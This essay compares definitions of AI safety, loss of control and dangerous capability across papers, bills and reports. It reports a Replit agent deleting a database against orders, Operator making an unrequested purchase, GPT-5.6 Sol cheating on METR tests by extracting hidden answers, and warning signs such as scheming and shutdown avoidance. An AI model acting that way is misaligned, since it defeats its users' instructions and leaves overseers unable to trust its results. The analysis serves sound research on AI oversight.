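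Severity depends partly on whose point of view we take. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, recalls that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain whether it is not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. Severity also depends on how we add up harm across people. Khlaaf and Myers West describe the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. If every day of disability counts as equally bad, one person disabled for a year is as bad as 365 people disabled for a day each. If each successive day counts as worse than the last, the one person's year is worse. A hiring tool that delays thousands of job searches by a week might therefore look better or worse than one that keeps a single applicant out of work for years.

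The phrase "not tolerable" means nothing until somebody sets a limit. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an IEC dictionary entry, leaves the limit to be decided case by case. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no society has agreed on such limits for AI, so the companies and organisations that promote it have been setting their own.

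Whether a definition covers a model or a whole system matters because a component can behave as specified and still cause harm. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) includes both preventing harm and ensuring that systems function as intended in its definition of AI safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to equating safety with meeting an intention, because the intended behavior is a requirement and may itself be harmful. For example, if an employer ordered a program that rejects women, the program would harm them by functioning as intended.

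In *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants counted a small drone as safe in one sense if it stays within permitted positions and so doesn't hit the ceiling. But they also said that people may perceive a system as unsafe even when it meets the technical definitions.

### Two test cases

Suppose an employer uses a program to rank job applicants. It has learned from the firm's past decisions, and it puts women below equally qualified men. Nobody intended this, and nobody suffers a physical injury. In the other case, a novice who wants to kill people asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen, and gets help that they could not have found elsewhere. (How much help makes a capability dangerous is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

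| Definition | Is the hiring tool a safety problem? | Is the help with a pathogen a safety problem? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic usage | No, because the harm is too mild | Yes, if the death toll could be catastrophic |
| Guide 51 | No, on the usual reading of "harm" | Right kind of harm, but deliberate misuse |
| Habli | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | No, it is a security event |
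| Lin and colleagues | Yes, because the harm is unintended | Depends on how the novice got the help |

Whether the hiring tool raises a safety issue depends on the kind of harm and its severity. Engineers have usually used "harm" to mean injury, death or severe psychological damage, although Guide 51's scope includes "people" and someone could argue that a lost job harms a person.

Whether the pathogen case counts as a safety matter depends mainly on intent. If the novice were instead a careless hobbyist who meant no harm, and the pathogen escaped, the chatbot's answers and the number of deaths could be the same, but under Habli's definition the event would be a safety accident instead of a security event. Guide 51's brief definition doesn't mention intent, so a reader could count either version. Khlaaf and Myers West don't consider the broad misuse of a model a safety hazard in the traditional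 sense, because engineers look for ways a particular system can fail in a particular setting.

Lin and colleagues' definitions leave a gap here. A novice who simply asks a question hasn't attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations, so this doesn't look like a failure of security. It isn't clearly a failure of safety either, because the novice intended the harm, even though the developer didn't. In their overview of chatbots, they class avoiding inherently harmful instructions as safety, and defending against people who trick the model into ignoring its safeguards as security. They acknowledge that misuse often falls under both. Whether the novice's case counts as a failure of safety or security may therefore depend on whether the novice had to trick the model.

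The hiring tool, which many people would consider a marginal case, is a safety problem under three of the five definitions. The pathogen case, a standard example of catastrophic risk, is clearly a safety problem under only two. It also qualifies under the Catastrophic Conception if "future" isn't taken literally, since the chatbot already exists. But calling the pathogen case a security problem doesn't make it less serious. Habli could agree with Harding and Kirk-Giannini that nobody should release the chatbot, and then their dispute over "safety" would only be about what the word means.

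Wang gets a similar result by comparing two American policy texts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats safety as a matter of harms such as discrimination, including those from ordinary use. SB 1047, a California bill still pending when Wang wrote, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could satisfy either text and fail the other.

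Comparing definitions can show where wordings diverge and on which dimension, but not whether people would agree if they all used the same wording, because they may not apply it as written. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would accept the broad definition if shown it, but would still treat bias and privacy as marginal. They distinguish the *manifest* concept, which people believe they are using, from the *operative* one, which determines how they apply the word. Wikipedia's entry on AI safety, for example, defined the field as preventing harmful consequences from AI in general, then described it as particularly concerned with existential risks. If Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right, people who adopt their wording could still disagree about the hiring tool without realizing it. Their evidence is a selection of quotations, so it doesn't show how common this mismatch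 is.

### The case for the broadest definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the broad definition because they think it best serves the purposes of explaining why the usual research topics belong to one field and reducing harm. They don't claim that it describes how people speak.

On the first, they point out that most technical safety research uses present-day models and has no special connection to catastrophe. Techniques for looking inside a model, or for making it resist hostile inputs, apply to mild harms as well as severe ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it learned from. They also deny that AI safety is only a branch of safety engineering, because that definition would exclude philosophical work on why an intelligent agent might seek power.

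For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects solely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering methods. They expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because the other two automatically give some useful projects a lower priority and leave some useful experts out of policy discussions.

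This is almost true by definition. A group that always picks the most effective project will do at least as well as one that must pick from a shorter list. But a broad definition doesn't ensure that people choose well. A funder might spread money evenly over everything called safety, or favour whatever is in the news, and a narrow definition could then protect work that would otherwise lose out.

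Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a related worry, that the broad definition would draw effort away from catastrophic risks. They reply that research on catastrophes would keep its priority if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it doesn't. Many people who prefer the narrow usage would guess that it does. So the dispute over the word is partly a dispute about which research prevents the most harm per hour of work, which choosing a definition can't settle.

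Their definition also depends heavily on what counts as "harm." It excludes research on whether an exercise of power is legitimate, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on how AI could help people flourish, because none of this is mainly about reducing harm. Yet it includes research on the private concentration of power. Research on whether a few companies should control the most capable models might therefore fall inside or outside the field, depending on whether the researcher calls such control harmful or illegitimate.

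### Whether the word has expanded

The broad usage might be an expansion of an older, narrower one. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues this from the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. In the 1970s, *bullying* meant intentional, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone weaker. It later came to include milder behaviour, such as single or unintended acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also came to include new kinds of behaviour, such as intimidation online and among adults at work, which he calls horizontal creep.

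Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering definition of safety, which covers harm to human health, property and the environment. They find vertical creep in proposals to test chatbots for effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, whereas engineers had looked for trauma and serious loss of mental function. They find horizontal creep in the extension of safety to systemic injustice, such as biased hiring, and to existential risk. By this baseline, both those who want to include bias and those who want to concentrate on extinction have broadened the definition.

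They attribute the expansion to AI systems doing things that older machines couldn't, such as holding a personal conversation with a lonely user. They don't judge whether it is good overall. They suggest that it could improve safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, because a writer has to specify which harms the argument covers when "safety" could mean many things. The drawbacks they list include factions within the field and the risk that the word becomes too vague to use. They quote John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

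The evidence shows that people now use "safety" for more than the engineering definition covers. It is weaker evidence that the meaning changed gradually, because Fearnley and Habli compare one field's definition with quotations from other fields and don't count uses over time. Some of the people they quote may never have used the engineers' definition, and so wouldn't have stretched it. Extinction is also an awkward example of a new kind of harm, because killing everyone is harm to human health on the largest possible scale. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes losing human autonomy and the ability to create a worthwhile future, neither of which engineers assessed.

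Others think the narrow usage is the new one. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, wrote that for most of the previous decade a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term, while people working on bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told him that this was backwards. She said that academic researchers and the trust-and-safety teams at technology companies had first worked out what safe algorithmic systems required, and had always understood safety broadly. In her view, the UK's AI Safety Institute tried to narrow the meaning to technical problems with future advanced systems, while the US government kept the broader one, which included young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers. Gyevnar and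 Kasirzadeh, whom Fearnley and Habli quote, similarly complain that attention to existential risk may have overshadowed decades of engineering work on reliable systems.

Albergotti and Nelson could both be right about the past. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky and their concern with existential risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who oppose the Catastrophic Conception, concede that it is as old as the phrase "AI safety". That favours Albergotti if the question is who used the phrase first. But Nelson was talking about the activity of making algorithmic systems safe, which people could do under other names. The two would still disagree about what the phrase should cover now, a kind of dispute that Plunkett and Sundell call a metalinguistic negotiation.

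Yudkowsky's answer to that question is to use different names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also preferred to name the particular concern, such as deepfakes. This is easy in conversation but harder for an institution, which usually has one name, one budget and a list of people to consult. Albergotti drew a comparison with the US workplace safety agency, which would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. But his objection is to giving one body too much to do, which governments could avoid by dividing the work, even if they kept a broad definition.

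### Security and the renamed institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute described its task quite broadly before it changed its name. Fearnley and Habli quote an earlier government document that included manipulation, influence on democracy, "biased outputs and reasoning, and systemic discrimination" among the properties relevant to safety. This doesn't fit well with Nelson's description of the institute as narrowly technical.

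The word "security" in the institute's new name is also ambiguous. Experts agree that AI security means protecting models from threats such as hacking, stolen data and poisoned training material, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*. Lin and colleagues define it in nearly the same way. But the renamed institute's list of risks included crimes involving chemical weapons and fraud, which people might commit with a working AI system. "Security" in its name therefore refers more to protecting the public and the state than to protecting the model. Under that meaning, the case of the novice with the pathogen is a security problem even if the chatbot answers a plain question.

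Albergotti found that the US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose name includes neither "safety" nor "security". A few months earlier, Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, had told Axios he feared people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue. He also warned against dividing problems too rigidly into bias and dangerous content.

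### The Chinese word *ānquán*

Chinese uses *ānquán* for both safety and security, so a translator into English has to choose between them. A draft Chinese standard came with its own English title, "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", but the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "safety" in most places. Someone who read only the English text might think the drafters had taken a position in the dispute over the British institute's name.

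The word also covers matters that few Western definitions mention. Sixth Tone, a news outlet in Shanghai, explains that *ānquán* refers to human control over AI as well as cybersecurity and "content security". Another Chinese standard for generative AI, also translated by CSET, lists more than 30 risks. Some are familiar elsewhere, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information. The standard also sets out how companies' systems should answer questions about China's political system and history. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety and security are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

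Translation explains only part of the difference. Even if translators always chose correctly between "safety" and "security" for *ānquán*, the parties would still disagree about which outcomes are harmful. A Chinese regulator could accept Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition as written and still count a chatbot's frank answer about Chinese political history as a harm that safety research should prevent.

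## Comparing definitions of control and loss of control

In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a production database, although its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as running commands on a computer.) Regaining control was simple, so the facts leave little to argue about, but people can still disagree about whether this was a *loss of control*. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them. They found that the event could count under one leading definition but not under another. (A later section covers the definitions that US and Chinese experts have written, and the phrase "meaningful human control" over weapons.)

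### The deleted database under three definitions

The European Commission released the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a voluntary tool that, as CSET explains, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code defines loss of control fairly broadly, as covering the risks that arise when people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its next sentence, which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, lists possible sources of these risks, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

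The International AI Safety Report, a review with input from a broad range of technical and policy experts, uses a narrower definition. Its January 2025 edition defined loss of control as a situation in which nobody controlled the AI systems any longer and there was "no clear path to regaining control".

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the broadest of the three in September 2025, in a bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, joined by "or". An AI system meets the definition if it:

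- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms; or
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

Only the last item mentions harm. A chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English would arguably meet the first item.

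The database case also meets the bill's first item, because the agent disobeyed an instruction. It fits the Code's wording too, if we assume the user lost the ability to "reliably direct" the agent. It doesn't meet the Report's definition, because there was an easy path to regaining control. Two people could therefore agree on every detail of what happened and still disagree about whether it was a loss of control, if one accepts the Code's wording and the other accepts the Report's.

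Whether the Code covers a case also depends on how we read the word "or". If a doctor says a patient has lost the ability to walk, talk or eat, we would normally assume the patient can do none of these. Read that way, the Code wouldn't cover a user who could still shut the agent down. Stix and colleagues treat the loss of any one ability as enough, at least on a literal reading. The bill is clearer because each item in its list is a complete description.

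They doubt, however, that the Code's drafters meant to include such small events. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and one deleted database would hardly meet those conditions. The argument is good, but its threshold comes from another part of the Code, so a reader who has only the definition could easily conclude that small events do count.

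The bill's breadth may matter less than it seems, because the bill would have the Department of Energy collect data on how likely the most heavily trained models are to cause various incidents, including loss-of-control scenarios. A low threshold could be sensible for that purpose, since minor disobedience might help predict something worse, but it would be a poor trigger for an emergency shutdown. Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), lists loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident but doesn't include the term among its definitions.

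### How hard it must be to regain control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* replaced "no clear path" with the requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues had asked whether the earlier wording covered cases where people could regain control, but only with great difficulty, and the new wording clearly covers them.

A case can meet one wording and not the other. Suppose an AI system runs in data centres that only a military strike could shut down. The path to regaining control is clear but extremely costly, so the case meets the 2026 wording and arguably not the 2025 one. Or suppose a program spreads across the internet, and nobody knows how to remove it for two days, until an engineer finds a cheap fix. The program meets the 2025 wording on the first day, when nobody can see a path to regaining control, but it never meets the 2026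 wording because the fix is cheap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has kept the older phrase.

The database case meets neither version. The 2026 Report puts present-day misbehaviour under *reliability*, the extent to which a system functions as intended, and reserves "loss of control" for hypothetical scenarios that require much greater capabilities. In February 2026 the report judged that current systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That was before OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, which a later section covers.

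Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the 2026 wording to plan for emergencies and says that this wording limits the term to scenarios with catastrophic or existential risk. The wording alone doesn't do this, because it mentions only how hard a system is to stop, which is a separate dimension from how much harm the system does. For example, a program that has copied itself onto millions of computers, where it only uses a little electricity, could be extremely costly to remove even though it does almost no harm.

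Gruetzemacher also points out that good preparation can turn an impossible recovery into a costly one. For example, energy infrastructure could have physical shutdown controls that no AI system can override. The same model behaving in the same way might therefore be stoppable in one country but not in another, so testing the model alone can't establish whether it could be stopped.

Definitions also differ on who must have lost control. If a thief copies a model and uses it for fraud, the developer can't shut the copy down, but the thief can. The Report's phrase "outside of anyone's control" excludes this case. The Senate bill seems to include it, since the model is operating beyond the scope that its designers intended.

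In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control from the operator's point of view. The AI system must diverge from its authorised constraints so far that the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". But their introduction refers to reverting the *system* to a previous safe state, rather than reverting outcomes. This difference affects the database case if there was no backup, because the user could then have restored the agent but not the data. The institute's one-line summary omits the operator and describes loss of control as "a state in which an AI system diverges from authorized constraints", which clearly covers the database case.

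The institute lists seven warning signs, including scheming, deception, actions to avoid shutdown, and the competent pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. Some of these count as loss of control under the Senate bill. Suppose a model disables its off switch in a laboratory test. The bill's sponsors could call this a loss-of-control scenario, while the institute would call it a warning, even if they agreed about everything else in the test. If such signs had appeared only in research settings, the institute's warning level would be 1 on a scale from 0 to 5.

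Both usages have precedents in other industries. Stix and colleagues found that the car industry uses "loss of control" for a vehicle that turns away from its driver's intended path, and aviation for a departure from the intended flight path. People can recover from both. In nuclear power, the phrase can mean a chain reaction that ends in an explosion, as at Chernobyl.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

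Because the definitions conflicted, Stix and colleagues looked at the disasters people describe when writing about losing control of AI. They worried that a vague term would cause false alarms over small events and make early signs of large ones harder to recognise. Their method had five steps.

1. They gathered 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies, mostly about the implications of future AI progress.
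2. They looked for scenarios, meaning passages that either told in detail how an outcome came about or gave a detailed argument for how an AI system could cause it.
3. They kept a scenario if at least one of four definitions could reasonably cover it. These were the three above, with the Report in its 2025 wording, and the one in the earlier Singapore Consensus. This left 40 scenarios.
4. They kept the 12 scenarios that were concrete enough to price. For half of these they found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the rest they made rough calculations.
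5. They plotted the 12 on a graph with two dimensions and divided it into three degrees.

Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Of the other eight, two involve engineered pandemics and two involve disrupted infrastructure. The remaining four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

The first dimension is *severity*, which is how many people the event affects and how badly. The second is *persistence*, or how hard it is to interrupt the harm. People may have to stop the AI system from causing more harm and stop whatever it has already set in motion.

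Stix and colleagues used economic cost to measure both dimensions. The costs ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so they used a logarithmic scale on which $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

They took the lower boundary from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion. Since log₁₀(1.4 × 10⁹) is about 9.146 and log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴) is about 14.740, the boundary's score is

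100 × 9.146 / 14.740 ≈ 62

| Degree | What it covers | Position on the scale | Scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain | Below 62 | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, difficult but possible to contain | From 62 to near the top | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | At the top | 4 |

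Each tenfold increase in cost adds only about 7 points, so a disaster that costs $55 trillion scores 93.

The deleted database is a deviation, and Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control. They also classify as a deviation a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without asking, after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option.

### What the graph can show

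Stix and colleagues used a single cost estimate to score both severity and persistence for each scenario, so a scenario with a severity of 80 also has a persistence of 80. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, regardless of what the 12 scenarios describe. The graph can't show whether severe events tend to be persistent, or whether the two dimensions ever vary separately.

They acknowledge this in a footnote, explaining that the scenarios contain little information about persistence, so its cost was difficult to calculate. They accept that severity and persistence aren't always equivalent, but believe they are "quasi-equivalent" for the scenarios on the graph. To support using cost, they cite research on blackouts, heatwaves and recessions, which tend to cost more the longer they last.

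Cost is therefore a reasonable rough guide to persistence, but a second dimension is useful when that guide fails. Suppose an AI system cuts off a region's electricity on the coldest night of the year and causes $20 billion in damage, but engineers shut the system down within an hour. Suppose also that the program that sits quietly on millions of computers costs $50 million over five years, and nobody can remove it.

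| | Power cut | Quiet program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | $20 billion | $50 million |
| Severity on Apollo's scale | 70 | 52 |
| Persistence on Apollo's scale | 70 | 52 |
| Degree, by score | Bounded loss of control | Deviation |
| Can people regain control? | Yes, within an hour | No |
| Loss of control in the 2026 Report's wording? | No | Yes |

The scale gets the order wrong for persistence, and it classifies both cases the opposite way from the Report. The written descriptions of the three degrees don't settle how to classify the quiet program either. It isn't a deviation, because nobody can contain it, and it isn't bounded loss of control, because it doesn't do great harm.

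Even persistence combines two durations that can differ, how long people lack control of an AI system and how long the resulting harm lasts. If an AI system helps to release a dangerous pathogen, people may be able to switch the system off in a minute but still need years to stop the disease. Persistence is then high even though they have regained control of the AI.

The lower boundary also has little support. The cheapest scenario cost $30 billion, which scores 71, so any line below 71 would have separated the scenarios in the same way. Stix and colleagues infer from the absence of cheaper scenarios that "loss of control" doesn't refer to small events. But they had mostly chosen works about future AI progress, where there is little reason to describe a deleted database in detail. The US assessment also used a lower threshold, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If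 an AI system did $500 million of damage to a power station in such an attack, this would count as a national-level event under the assessment but would score 59 on Apollo's scale, which makes it a deviation.

Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that none of their boundaries is exact. The upper one is only illustrative, because they found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe. They note that extinction may be overrepresented among the 12 scenarios because it is easy to price, and suggest that effects on health or wellbeing might be better measures than money.

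Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp". It recommends that laws keep the three degrees apart, because each calls for different duties and responses. This advice is sensible and doesn't depend on the graph. A regulator could follow it by assessing separately how much harm an event did and how hard it was to stop, as long as it also had a category for events like the quiet program.

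### Control as setting and achieving goals

In the preprint *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that people who discuss losing control rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal doesn't count if it is certain to be met anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Success by luck doesn't count either, so winning an honest lottery isn't control. They also mention a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because they can't cook. Similarly, people with an obedient AI system may still not get what they want.

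In this account, an *entity*, such as a person, a company or humanity, sets the goals, and a *system* is whatever it uses to achieve them. An entity needs four things to be in control, and the last column of the table below applies them to the database case.

| Requirement | What it means | The database case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-setting | The entity can set goals and later change them | Met, since the user could say what the agent should and shouldn't do |
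| Control loop | The system senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts | Failed, since nothing stopped the deletion in time |
| Requisite variety | The system has enough capacity to deal with disturbances | Depends partly on whether there was a backup |
| Goal alignment | The parts of the system pursue goals that fit the entity's goals and each other | Failed, since the agent acted against its instructions |

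Control also depends on who has it and at what level. The user lost control of the database, but the user's employer may still have been able to serve its customers, and humanity could set and achieve its goals as well as before. If Ana calls the event a loss of control and Ben disagrees, she may be thinking of the user and he may be thinking of humanity. They can both accept that the user lost control at the level of this task, and then discuss whether that is serious enough to report.

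People can lose control in this sense without an AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a court overwhelmed by fake evidence that people generated with AI. The court can no longer reliably reach sound verdicts, but no AI system controls it. A definition based only on whether someone can direct or shut down a model would exclude this case, since the model may have done exactly what its user asked.

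A definition this broad includes many ordinary failures. If a shop misses its sales target because a competitor uses AI to set prices, it has lost some control over its sales. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control have been happening for a long time. But a safety team with ten staff couldn't use the definition to decide which ones to work on.

The four requirements don't remove the need for thresholds either. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what "plausible" and "reliable" mean. One failure in several hundred tasks wouldn't show that control was lost if the user wanted the agent to follow instructions 99% of the time, but a single failure would be enough if the goal was to avoid losing any live data.

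Barrett and colleagues use a more limited idea of control from safety engineering. A controller keeps a system within safety constraints, and has lost control when the system violates them. If one constraint is that an agent never deletes live data without approval, then the Replit agent's user lost control. The constraints apply to the whole system, so engineers have to examine how its components interact. Somebody also has to write the constraints down first. A hospital or a software company could do this, but it is unclear who would do it for humanity.

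### Gradual disempowerment

In a hypothetical example of what researchers call *gradual disempowerment*, people hand most of the decisions in banks, ministries and newsrooms to AI systems over thirty years. Every system follows its instructions, and its operator could switch it off. But no business can afford to be the only one that switches its systems off, officials no longer understand the decisions they sign, and elections change very little.

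Chin and colleagues can count this as loss of control because their definition requires only that people have become less able to set goals and achieve them. It doesn't require a system to act against its instructions, or a particular moment when things went wrong. In the example, voters can still want a different economic policy but can't bring it about, and officials who don't understand their decisions may struggle to set sensible goals at all. Humanity has lost some control at a higher level even though each operator still controls one system.

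Stix and colleagues say they exclude human disempowerment because of their method and the uncertain nature of the subject. They needed outcomes concrete enough to price, and a slow loss of influence is hard to price. The economy might even grow while it happens. The net economic cost would then be zero or negative, and the logarithm in their formula is undefined for those values.

Other definitions also disagree about this case.

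| Definition | Does the gradual case count? |
| --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably not, because each operator can direct its system and switch it off |
| U.S. Senate bill | No, unless the systems also behave unpredictably and harm humanity |
| Institute for Security and Technology | No, because no system has left its authorised constraints |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | It would be "passive" loss of control, which the main discussion sets aside |
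| *2026 Singapore Consensus* | Yes, if there is no clear path back |
| Gruetzemacher | Yes, if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
| Apollo Research | Outside its scope |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, at the level of humanity |

The Report and Gruetzemacher use the same sentence to define loss of control. But a footnote in the Report limits its discussion to *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. The Report only partly covers the passive kind, in a section on human autonomy. Gruetzemacher lists gradual disempowerment as an example of *accidental* loss of control. The two therefore cover different sets of events, though a reader who knew only that they share a definition could easily assume otherwise.

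The Institute for Security and Technology's report has a similar problem. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as models exert influence across social, economic and decision-making domains, but the report's definition doesn't cover models that stay within their authorised constraints, however much influence they have.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments, AI developers and others establish a clear, shared definition of loss of control, with criteria for detecting it. An emergency team could reasonably leave gradual disempowerment out of such a definition, since there may never be a clear moment to raise the alarm, but a ministry deciding how much of its work to hand to AI systems would have good reason to include it.

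## Comparing definitions of dangerous capability

An AI model can have a dangerous capability without ever having harmed anyone. When people call a capability dangerous, they are partly predicting what would happen if somebody used it. That depends on more than the model, and at least six dimensions matter.

| Dimension | Question | Example: a model that looks for flaws in software |
| --- | --- | --- |
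| Capability | What can the model do? | It can find a new flaw in a web browser |
| Propensity | What does it tend to do? | It usually refuses to exploit the flaws it finds |
| Affordance | What do its tools and surroundings allow? | It can run code but has no internet connection |
| User | Who is using it? | A professional tester, or a bored teenager |
| Marginal risk | What does it add to existing means? | Older tools would have found the flaw in a week |
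| Severity | How bad would the result be? | A crashed browser, or a hospital without its records |

Two engineers could watch a model find a flaw and disagree about whether this is a dangerous capability, because one is thinking of a teenager and the other of criminals who already have good tools.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

The simplest test of whether a model can do something, asking it once and seeing whether it succeeds, is unreliable. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) explain why with the example of Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If we show Kevin one vase, he might guess right. If the room is dark, he might get it wrong even though he has the skill. He might also get a hundred vases right because he has seen those hundred before and remembers the labels,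 in which case he couldn't judge a new one.

Under one definition, a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to. This doesn't require the model to have intentions. It counts as trying to do X if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

One test for this is to change the question and check whether the answer changes when it should. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. A model told to always output 57 also gets the original question right, but its answer stays the same when 23 becomes 24. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there may be no irrelevant changes to test.

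An evaluator who follows their procedure runs many tasks under several sets of conditions, which include the prompt wording, content filters and external tools. The evaluator discards outputs where the model wasn't trying and checks how often it succeeds on the rest. A model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. A model that refuses to write malware may therefore still be able to write it if another prompt gets it to comply. This separates capability from propensity, but it also makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since it might succeed under conditions nobody has tried.

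Definitions also have to say how often is "reliably". *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, so a single failure shows very little. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a minimum probability of success within a fixed budget of computing power. The budget can matter a great deal. Suppose a model produces a working attack on a program in 3% of its attempts. If we require success half the time and allow one attempt, the model lacks the capability. But if the attacker can make 100 independent attempts and check each one at home, the probability that at least one works is

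1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same model now passes easily. The result would be different if every failed attempt alerted the victim. In a related footnote, Harding and Sharadin say that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, a single success in any situation may be a concern.

The definitions also distinguish what a model can do on its own from what a person can do with it. A model that can't create malware on its own may still enable inexperienced programmers to create it.

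### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026 the non-profit research group METR (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol completes software tasks, using a scale called the 50% time horizon. This is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

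GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to treat these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What it measures |
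| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How often the model solves the task as intended, given how it behaves |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How often it succeeds when it doesn't cheat |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None published | How often it gets a passing result by any route |

The 11.3-hour figure follows METR's standard method and combines capability with propensity, because a model that could have solved a task honestly but cheated gets no credit for it. The 71-hour figure comes closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, if cheating counts as not trying to solve the task. But they warn that the result becomes less reliable as the evaluator discards more outputs, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The 71-hour figure could also be too high. If the model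 cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution, discarding those attempts removes its failures.

The figure of over 270 hours isn't a sensible measure of programming skill. But finding hidden answers is also a capability, and someone worried about AI systems escaping their restrictions might care about it more than about programming.

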